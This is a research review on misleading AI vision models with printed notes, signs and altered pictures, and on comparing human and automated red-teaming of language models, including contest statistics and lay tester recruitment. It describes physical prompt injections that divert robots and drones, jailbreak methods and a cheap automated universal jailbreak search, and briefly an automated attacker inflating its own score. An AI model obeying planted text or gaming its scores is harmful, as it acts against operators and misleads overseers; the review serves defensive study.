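The best-known case of misleading evidence comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021), a study of OpenAI's model CLIP. When the researchers put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Gizmodo reported that CLIP gave this answer with higher confidence than it had given the correct one.

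CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of phrases and choosing the closest match. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) explains that a word written in the picture also affects the match, sometimes more than the object's appearance does.

Later work found the weakness in many models besides CLIP, although OpenAI had described it as peculiar to that model. Iranmanesh and Liu cite the SCAM benchmark, in which handwritten labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average.

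In their own experiment, they put stickers in a household robot's simulated homes. The stickers misled the robot in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8 per cent), often causing it to pick up and deliver the wrong object. The robot stored the wrong label in its map, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view, much as some cars in Wang and colleagues' tests kept signs in memory.

The 59 episodes came from a set of 1,199. The robot could not complete most of that set even without stickers, so the rate applies only to tasks it could handle. The researchers also had to add CLIP to the robot's software, because they judged that its standard detector would not respond to writing. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong when a robot's software responds to writing, but not that any robot on sale has this weakness.

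### Printed notes on a robot's table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested whether models would follow instructions on a printed note. They photographed a real robot's table from above, with toy fruit, three coloured baskets and the note. A model then had to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the correct basket. No robot carried out the plans. An attack succeeded if the plan followed the note instead of the operator's instruction.

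The notes were in plain language and involved no computation, so they are low-tech deception in the strict sense. The researchers also checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the note.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Followed it when mentioned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

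The success rate is roughly the product of the other two columns, because the note appeared in the model's reasoning in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks. An operator who saved that reasoning could therefore probably work out afterwards what had happened, which is rarely possible when a detector misses a painted truck.

A friendly note with no instruction never changed the result, so the content of the other notes must have caused the errors. Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never worked either. Notes containing a claim of authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the operator's command. The average over all 20 notes understates the risk because an attacker can reuse the most effective note, which succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, averaged over the three models.

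More detailed commands did not protect the models. Gemini's error rate was 41.2 per cent when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule and 21.3 per cent when the command was short. The researchers suggest that stating a rule gives a note something to overwrite.

Each model faced 1,800 attack trials, made up of 180 situations repeated ten times. The repeats add little evidence because they were run at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. All three models are also well behind the frontier of late 2026.

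Simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.3 per cent for Gemini. Covering all writing before the picture reached the model cut the rate to zero for all three models, but a robot that works this way could not read the label on a medicine bottle.

### Signs for small vehicles and simulated drones

Burbano and colleagues showed printed signs to a small robot car that had stopped behind an obstacle. GPT-4o output a command to drive on in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the sign's position, compared with 4 per cent without a sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in 42 to 54 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent without one. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, the drone always went to the clear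 roof.

A computer search had chosen the words and colours of these signs, so they were not low-tech. But the researchers also tried words from their list in plain lettering, such as black on white. With GPT-4o, plain lettering reduced the success rate from 84 to 66 per cent for driving, from 92 to 87 per cent for a drone looking for a police car, and from 73 to 26 per cent for landing. When the researchers optimised the colours but not the words, the rates were 58, 0 and 6 per cent, so the words mattered more than the design. Anyone can write words on a sign, but someone without the search program would have to guess which ones work.

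Ling, Hu and colleagues also used a computer to select the wording of their signs in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). In navigation tests on a small real vehicle, the signs succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time against six older models. In a separate comparison, success rates were 81 to 99 per cent at one metre but only 5 to 36 per cent at five metres, where people also found the text hard to read. The drop at longer range protects a vehicle less than it seems to, because the text looks larger as the vehicle approaches.

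### Telling useful signs from misleading ones

A model that ignored all writing would resist these attacks, but it would also miss useful text, such as a warning that the microwave is broken. Chang and colleagues therefore tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text overlaid on digital pictures. Without any added defence, GPT-4o's plans followed helpful text 65 per cent of the time and misleading text 8 per cent. The newer GPT-5 followed helpful text 3.7 per cent of the time and misleading text never. GPT-5 could read the text well but mostly left it out of its plans, so its perfect score against misleading text does not show that it can tell misleading text from helpful text.

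The researchers then split the task so that one component reported the text in the scene and another judged whether it deserved attention before the model planned. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97 per cent of helpful text and still no misleading text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results, but DeepSeek's small model followed only 38 per cent of helpful text. How well a model can obey real signs while resisting false ones therefore depends partly on how engineers build the system around it. The researchers did not test text written by people who knew about the judging component and were trying to get past it.

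Some newer models still have this problem. In *MemHarmBench* (November 2026), an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 took up text planted in the images of web pages in 96 of 240 runs, compared with 6 of 240 when the images were clean. When the same words appeared as ordinary page text, the agent took them up about as often, in 102 of 240 runs. These were digital pages in a closed test environment, and Haiku is the smallest model in its family, so the result may not apply to a larger model that sees a paper sign through a camera. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found in *Reading Between the Pixels* that susceptibility differs so much between models that no single defence suits them all.

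### Familiar things with one change

Some tricks involve no writing. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures of familiar things with one detail altered, such as a bird with a third leg or a sports logo with an extra stripe. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and the best model reached 20.25 per cent. About three-quarters of their answers gave the usual number instead of the number in the picture.

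Newer models do better. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3 per cent on the same benchmark, about three times the best result of 2025. The two scores may not cover exactly the same mix of questions, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress.

The improvement is uneven. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a different set of altered pictures reduced GPT-5's counting accuracy from 93.2 to 15.1 per cent. But GPT-5 scored higher on altered industrial pictures (85.1 per cent) than on the originals (72.6 per cent).

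*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an altered one. People answered correctly for 97.5 per cent of the altered pictures, while 16 models averaged 49.5 per cent on four-option multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. But when they switched it on for four open models, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on average, and warning the models that some pictures were altered added a similar amount.

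The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number in about 65 per cent of cases with a part missing and in 22 to 36 per cent of cases with one added. A dummy vehicle that lacks a part might therefore fool such a model more easily than one with an extra part, though nobody seems to have tested this with real objects.

### Hidden writing, odd settings and camouflage

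People can also read messages that current models miss. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) overlaid two texts, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten volunteers read the shaded text correctly 96.3 per cent of the time. None of the six models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored above 1 per cent, even after the researchers told them exactly where to look.

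When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text in at least 93.7 per cent of cases. An agent that can resize a picture before reading it might therefore avoid the problem. The test used a special font and digital images, so it does not show whether the results would be the same for a printed version seen through a camera.

An unusual setting can also mislead a model, as it did the older networks that missed a cow on a beach. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested 18 vision-language models and two detectors on photographs that contained objects unexpected in their setting or lacked expected ones. Accuracy fell significantly, as models missed obvious objects and reported ones that were not there.

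*Align and Surpass Human Camouflaged Perception* (2025) reported that the multimodal models of its time failed to detect camouflaged objects. *CFCamo* (2026) improved a small open model's detection of such objects with extra training, while keeping its scores on four general tests within 1 per cent of their previous level. No frontier model of late 2026 appears to have a published camouflage score.

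GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 also appear to have no published results on the other tricks in this section. On *VibePrevisBench* (2026), a test of building 3D scenes, the gains from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 and from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 came mainly on tasks with visual input. This indirect evidence suggests that the newest models may do better on these tricks too, but a model can get better at rebuilding a scene without becoming less likely to be fooled by a note in it.

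### Whether broad training closes more gaps than reading opens

One view is that broad training removes the gaps that people exploited with cardboard and paint. A frontier model's training data includes boxes, costumes and acrobats, unlike that of the detector the Marines fooled. Two findings fit this view. Chatbots recognised a striped Russian truck, and drawn stubble seldom fooled the general-purpose model in the age-check study.

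The altered pictures show a limit to this argument. Broad training helps a model recognise a truck under unfamiliar paint, but it also biases the model towards reporting the usual number of wheels. It should therefore help most against tricks that make a familiar object look strange, and least against tricks that pass off an unusual object as a normal one.

The opposing view is that models that can read and follow instructions can be fooled in new ways by people with no technical skill. Samarakoon and colleagues' notes are the best evidence for this, because they were ordinary sentences on paper, which a detector that cannot read would not have followed. But developers can reduce this weakness by adding a sentence of instruction or a separate judging step, without the retraining that a new paint pattern may require.

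Both views are probably right about different tricks. A broader model is likely to be harder to fool with paint when it only has to spot vehicles. If it also acts on what it reads, handwritten instructions may undo part of that gain, unless its developers have decided whose writing it should follow.

### Products and laboratory evidence

The risk is greatest for robots and drones that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. Chang and colleagues name Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as one such system, though they did not test it. Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial drone controllers can run vision-language models. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists research systems in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash direct robots from images, so researchers are already directing robots with newer models than those in the published tests of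 physical signs.

The results apply less to driverless cars. Ling and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that vision-language models were too slow to control a car from moment to moment, and served mainly to describe and analyse road scenes. A misleading sign could still corrupt such a description, but corrupting a description is not the same as making the car accelerate.

All the experiments with written signs used simulations, photographs or small research vehicles. None tested a robot or drone that a customer was using, where other sensors, a fixed list of permitted actions or a human operator might stop a bad plan. There appear to be no public reports of anyone misleading such a product with a written sign outside a test.

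## Whether people find failures in frontier models that automated attacks miss

People have fooled cameras with costumes and printed signs that the engineers had not tested, which suggests a reason to ask outsiders to test frontier models too. Designers test the cases they imagine, such as DARPA's walking Marines, and miss others that outsiders think of, such as the children's fake beards. Some of the missed cases matter because a customer or an attacker will eventually try them. A developer who accepts this reasoning should expect outsiders to find failures that its own tests miss.

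Each premise is only partly true. Gilmer and colleagues described the road-sign shirt six years before Carr filmed his, so specialists sometimes foresee such tricks. Outsiders also copy one another, as the children facing age checks did.

The argument also assumes that no easier method would find the same failures. This is usually true for cameras, since somebody has to paint the truck or wear the beard. But a program can easily vary text. It can send a model a message, score the reply, change the wording and repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. The developer does not need outsiders if they find only what such a program would have found.

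Most studies that compare human attackers with automated ones use two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where a model will read them, such as in an email or on a web page, to make it act against its user. The printed notes on the robot's table were prompt injections.

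Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient attacks needing little compute broke the defences of image classifiers far more reliably than any person could, whereas skilled people routinely did better than algorithms against language models. An algorithm can change a pixel value slightly, but in text it has to replace whole words or pieces of words, and a small change in wording can alter the reply unpredictably.

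### People and a program on the same 29 scenarios

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their designers' reported tests, which typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic algorithm. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most.

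Some of the attacks came from algorithms and others from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both the contestants and one of the algorithms, an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts, attacked the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries for each.

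The 100 per cent figure is for all the contestants combined. If 100 people each had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4 per cent of the time. A crowd can therefore get a perfect score even if most of its members would do much worse than the program.

Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent of them, about two scenarios more than the search, which beat the other two contestants. Nasr and colleagues add that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even this comparison is rough.

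The search also ran only once per scenario. If three runs each had a 31 per cent chance of failing, independently of one another, all three would fail only 3 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but the researchers expected restarts to help significantly. The result is good evidence that a paid crowd found more failures than one run of one program did in 2025, but weak evidence that a larger budget would not have let the program catch up.

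The comparison also counts broken scenarios rather than new ideas, so a contestant got as much credit for reusing a well-known trick as for inventing a new one. When the researchers looked quickly through the search's output, they noticed no strategies beyond those already in the literature or on the internet.

### Conversations and single messages

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap. Professional testers attacked four defences that other researchers had added to a small language model. The study's team, mostly from the company Scale AI, used 240 harmful requests from a standard test set. Up to three testers tried each request, each for at most 30 minutes, and reviewers and a language model checked the apparent successes.

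For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On the three defences where the team could run both human and automated attacks, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher.

The testers could hold a conversation, but each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92 per cent of the testers' successes took more than one message. Much of the gap may therefore come from longer exchanges rather than human ingenuity, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates.

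Programs can now hold such conversations. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), four reasoning models tried to jailbreak other models over many turns and had an overall success rate of 97.14 per cent, according to an updated version of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). The experiment does not show that these models would have beaten Scale AI's testers, but they did not have the restriction that limited the earlier programs.

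Li and colleagues' results also suggest that automated scores can rank defences in the wrong order. A defence called CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than one called RR, but human testers had more success against CYGNET. A developer who chose between the two on the automated scores might therefore have picked the one that people broke more easily. However, the automated results for CYGNET came from its designers' own paper, so the conditions differed.

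Most of the testers had already worked on at least three frontier language models before release, and all had university degrees. They were less comfortable with a separate set of biology questions, which they put to a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge of the subject. They had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the team removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points. Their experience in attacking models apparently made up for some of the missing subject knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of how people with neither would do.

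### Contests that pay for results

People have competed publicly to attack language models since at least 2023, when the worldwide HackAPrompt competition was held. Nasr and colleagues cite it as one of the cases in which human experts did better than algorithms. Two members of the HackAPrompt organisation later ran the contest for the Nasr study.

The company Gray Swan held a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Entrants attacked agents (models that can use tools to act for a user) in simulated workplaces, for example by trying to make them disclose private data or take a forbidden action. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin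 and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller contest held late in 2025.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring contest, entrants broke every model on every kind of behaviour they targeted. In the later contest, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. Success rates there ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

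About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each contest, but these rates do not show whether the later models were safer, because the later contest had different scenarios and a stricter definition of success. Even within one contest, the rate depends on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7 per cent for the spring contest because it divides successes by user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts.

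Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for such reasons. To compare two rates, a reader needs to know what counted as success, what the attackers were trying to get, and what conditions they worked under, including the number of tries. As with the age checks, an attack that rarely works on a single try can be likely to work at least once over many tries, and a study could accurately report either rate.

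The contests also didn't compare people with automated attacks, so they show that people can find many failures, but not that automated attacks would have missed them.

### Who the contestants are

Contest entrants are a poor guide to what lay red-teamers could do. Gray Swan designed its platform for security researchers, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the entrants expert red-teamers. The prizes also rewarded persistence. Some entrants may have used scripts, which Nasr and colleagues suspect produced part of the repetitive traffic in their own contest.

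Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes to the wording. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, all from one person, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

A newcomer who finds many failures, but only in weak models, would also tell the developer of a well-defended model very little. Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models in the contest, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, never worked on Opus.

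Data from Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, give a better idea of how ordinary participants perform. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while the most active user made 37,698. About 41 per cent never solved a challenge. These users had chosen to visit a site for attacking AI, so a random sample of the public would probably do worse.

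### Simple attacks by professionals

Microsoft's red team has tested a wider range of products than any of these contests covered. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations up to October 2024. One of its eight lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In the team's experience, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better.

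A gradient attack takes a lot of computing and usually needs full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide. The model is also only one part of a product, so an attacker can combine weaknesses in several parts. In one operation, a red team used a simple test to find that a model's safeguards were much weaker for pictures than for typed text. Safety training had left this gap, and the team did not need a gradient to find it.

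This is a judgement from long experience. The team did not run both kinds of attack on every product and count the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues also rely partly on Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages for their account of what real attackers do, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence for the same claim.

As in the phishing contest, simple attacks sometimes took expertise. In another operation, the team wrote every prompt by hand but combined them in several stages, which required understanding how the product's parts fitted together. Without it, someone could have typed the same prompts but probably wouldn't have known where to put them.

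The same team also depends on automation. It built a tool called PyRIT because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. Two of its eight lessons are that automation helps cover more of the risks and that the human element is crucial. Its advice against gradients therefore doesn't rule out automated attacks, many of which now use ordinary language instead of gradients.

### Programs that attack in ordinary language

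On Crucible, users eventually solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges on which they used some automation, and 47.6 per cent of those they attempted only by hand. They used automation in about 5 per cent of cases.

People who write programs to attack a model are probably more skilled and persistent already, so the gap does not measure the effect of automation alone. Mulla and colleagues also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which builds persistence into the definition. Working by hand was sometimes quicker, especially on challenges that required creative reasoning. A person had written or set up each program, so the study compares people using software with people working without it.

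The strongest evidence for automation comes from OpenAI. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a model of the same name to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. They tested it on scenarios from the contest of late 2025, replacing the contestants' attacks with new ones and using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which did not have this training, did about as well as the contestants when it had to write one attack without trying it out, and better when it could test its attempts on the target. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above the contestants'.

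This result reverses the ranking that Nasr and colleagues found less than a year earlier, though on different scenarios and with a different measure. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1 before submitting an attack. If some of the contestants' attacks came from sessions with other models, the comparison favoured GPT-Red. Even so, such an advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because GPT-5.5 matched the contestants without any practice.

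OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4 per cent, and none of the contestants' old attacks worked. But the contestants had written those attacks for earlier models, and Nasr and colleagues had shown that results from a fixed list of old attacks can be misleading. A fair test of GPT-5.6 against people would let them adapt their attacks to it.

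Automated attacks have also improved without training on that scale. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (October 2026) reports an overall success rate of 63.2 per cent against agents doing telecoms, office, customer-records and coding tasks. The researchers found that the model under attack was good at diagnosing why an attempt had failed but bad at suggesting the next one, so they gave the two jobs to separate sessions.

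A high success rate may also just reflect an easy target. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), an automated assessment of the open model Llama Scout produced 674 attacks, and 85 per cent succeeded. But undisguised requests also succeeded 80 per cent of the time, so a person could have broken the model simply by asking.

### What a finding costs

Dividing the prize money by the number of successes gives about $2.80 per success in the spring contest and $4.60 in the later one. These figures leave out the cost of running the models and judging the results, and the time of entrants who won nothing. Even the professional testers in Li and colleagues' study needed 13 to 17 minutes on average for a successful attack, not counting the time they spent on failures.

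Automated attacks instead cost a lot at the start and little for each further attempt. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a trained language model into a product. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented for a language model. They give no price, but few other organisations could afford such a run. OpenAI can now use GPT-Red on each new model.

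Large-scale search can also defeat safeguards that have held up well against people. Human testers found a single universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests, in about 3,700 hours of testing one version of Anthropic's safeguards. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated search found one using about 660,000 queries, costing about $330.

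The $330 does not include the months AISI specialists spent developing the search. The search also triggered so many alarms that a company watching for repeated violations could probably have stopped an ordinary customer from completing it. One human tester had also succeeded, so people could find this kind of weakness too, but the search took much less human time once the program existed.

A universal jailbreak is worth far more to a developer than one success in a single contest scenario, so cost per finding would be a misleading measure. The cost per serious weakness that the developer did not already know about would be a better one, but none of these studies reports it.

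Automated testing also still needs people to check the results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used language models and automatic detectors to judge which attacks succeeded. The researchers would have preferred human judges, but for some harms only a specialist could have told whether the answer was dangerous. Nasr and colleagues saw one of their automated attackers raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence. Without a person reading the output, such a program could report thousands of failures that do not matter.

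### Who chooses what to test

In all of the direct comparisons, the organisers decided in advance what the attacker should achieve and what counted as success. People and programs then competed to find words that worked. This tests whether people search better than programs, but the argument from cameras is mainly about whether outsiders think of tests that the designers had not considered. Carr, for example, came up with his own test, which was whether a T-shirt could stop a Waymo.

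Wallace and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack" that GPT-Red did not consider. GPT-Red works from scenarios that OpenAI converted from its existing training tasks, so its testing may miss situations those scenarios don't cover. It has had less training on pictures and long conversations, where people have found weaknesses by simple means.

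One attack's history offers a little evidence about where new ideas come from. Wallace and colleagues highlight a strategy that GPT-Red discovered during training and describe it as independently novel at the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed a very similar one among the contestants' common strategies in July 2025. GPT-Red may have arrived at it independently, or the model it started from may have been trained on a description of it. Either way, people found it first, but GPT-Red could reach it without copying a contestant directly, which weakens the case for depending on people to supply the idea.

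Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more distinctive role for people, which is helping to define new categories of harm. Existing test sets cover only harms that somebody has already defined, so when a model gains a new ability, Microsoft's team explores what the ability might be used for. Others can then turn the new categories into tests. The team's members are professionals, so this supports the value of human judgement more directly than that of lay testers.

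A direct test would give outsiders and an automated attacker the same product and the same budget, without a list of scenarios. Specialists would judge how serious each failure was without knowing which side found it, and then count the serious failures that each side found and the other missed. The automated attacker might still do well, because a language model can also propose scenarios. None of the studies above was set up this way.

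Known safeguards are becoming harder to break by hand. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that AISI experts have found jailbreaks for every model they have tested in two years. But Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A lay tester with half an hour would have little chance against such a model. These times, though, are for harms that the developer had already tried to prevent. If the developer has overlooked a harm, there may be no safeguard to defeat, and a person could come across the failure by asking an ordinary question.

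## How to recruit and organise lay red-teamers

If lay testers are most useful for thinking of tests that a developer has overlooked, an organiser has to leave them free to do so. The Marines who played against the DARPA robot had that freedom. They had spent six days in front of the machine, and to win they had to touch it undetected, using any method they chose. The published retellings mention no briefing on how the detector worked.

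Nobody has tested which of these features mattered, or whether anyone at all could have beaten that detector. The Marines' job had also taught them to move without being seen, so an organiser might look for people whose skills suit the task, even if they know nothing about machine learning. Similarly, many of the product designers' ideas in Petrelli and colleagues' study defeated face recognition, although nobody had told the designers what the system could do.

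### Programmes open to non-specialists

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. The event had little in common with the Marines' game. Participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, so anyone who tried them all had an average of less than two and a half minutes per task. Participants also had a handout describing known attacks.

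The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Graders accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42 per cent, though the slides give the rate as 45.39 per cent. The five most popular tasks accounted for 44 per cent of the conversations. Participants held 2,350 conversations trying to get a hidden credit card number out of a model, but only 191 trying to show that a model treated minority and majority groups inconsistently.

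ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that graders accepted 76 per cent of submissions showing faulty maths. Developers already knew that chatbots of the time made these mistakes, so the number of accepted submissions is a poor measure of new weaknesses. More usefully, the organisers' later summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), reports that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. A user could therefore cause the same errors by accident.

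The AI Village, which hosts these events, then changed the format. It explained in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers took part in the 2024 event, an open-ended contest on one model, OLMo, with cash for accepted reports. They had to find flaws that the model's documentation did not mention, as a winner explained in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. The 2025 event offered bounties for showing that existing evaluations were incomplete or wrong (AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*). These formats probably produce more useful reports, but they demand more technical skill. In 2024, every participant had to use a software framework for testing models.

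Adversarial Nibbler, an online competition whose first round ran from July to October 2023, was closer to the Marines' game. Participants' only goal was to find a request that looked safe but made an image generator produce an unsafe picture. They could use any words and take as long as they liked. One participant asked for a slightly stubbed toe with "nothing gory" and got a bloody image.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 people tried at least one request and 88 submitted something. They submitted 1,518 pairs of request and picture, and a majority of the trained raters judged about 70 per cent of the pictures unsafe. One person supplied about 37 per cent of the submissions. The median participant tried only seven requests, so offering unlimited time doesn't ensure that people will use it. The rewards were a place on a leaderboard and a chance to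 publish, and the organisers mainly approached academics, so many participants probably had more technical knowledge than the public.

The competition offers some evidence that outsiders have ideas the organisers lack. In 56 per cent of submissions, the participant described the method as "other" or as no particular attack. The researchers read the explanations and added two categories to their list, one for wordplay and one for knowledge of a religion, culture or history. They did not run an automated attacker for comparison.

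Singapore's government has run a red-teaming challenge for participants from across Asia. In the first round, launched in late 2024, people from nine countries looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. In the second, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Each of the second round's seven tasks had a clear goal, which was to obtain a hidden piece of text.

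Rankiteo's *Humane Intelligence* describes an August 2024 invitation for US residents to join ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing AI risks. The invitation alone does not show who took part or what they found. The non-profit Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the 2023 DEF CON event, ran a month-long bounty on accessibility in October and November 2025. That December it released its red-teaming app as open source (Humane Intelligence's *Insights*), so a school or a disability charity could now run an exercise without building a platform.

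None of these programmes matches the Marines' game on every point. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six earlier exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON event, and found none that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and ample resources.

### Where people get their ideas

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people about why and how they attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Many of the people were researchers or software engineers, but the group also included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

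Most of the red-teamers attacked models out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also concerned about harm, and one wanted to show that companies did not have their models under control. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They worked largely by trial and error and often didn't know why an attack had worked, as was true of the children with age checks.

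Inie and colleagues approached the people who were most active in online discussions, so their interviews are better evidence about enthusiasts than about beginners. They also cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants. People without computing training could break models, but those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better, so practice probably helps.

The interviewees relied heavily on one another. One described the community as perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who adopted each other's ideas, and compared it to improvised comedy, in which "you mess around with the same idea over and over". Some professionals also began by collecting what Twitter users had already tried. Sharing ideas this way spreads skill quickly, but many testers in a large group may end up trying the same ideas.

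### How many testers are enough

The formula for repeated attempts at an age check, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one member of a panel will find a particular flaw, where p is the share of people who would find it in the time available and n is the number of independent testers.

If one person in a hundred would find the flaw, a group of 24 testers has a 21 per cent chance of finding it, and a group of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. The table also gives the chances for more common and rarer flaws.

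| Share of people who would find the flaw | 24 testers | 300 testers | 3,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 21% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |

About two dozen testers are enough to find common flaws but will miss most rare ones. If 300 independent testers all fail to find a flaw, the organiser can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar people would find it in the same time.

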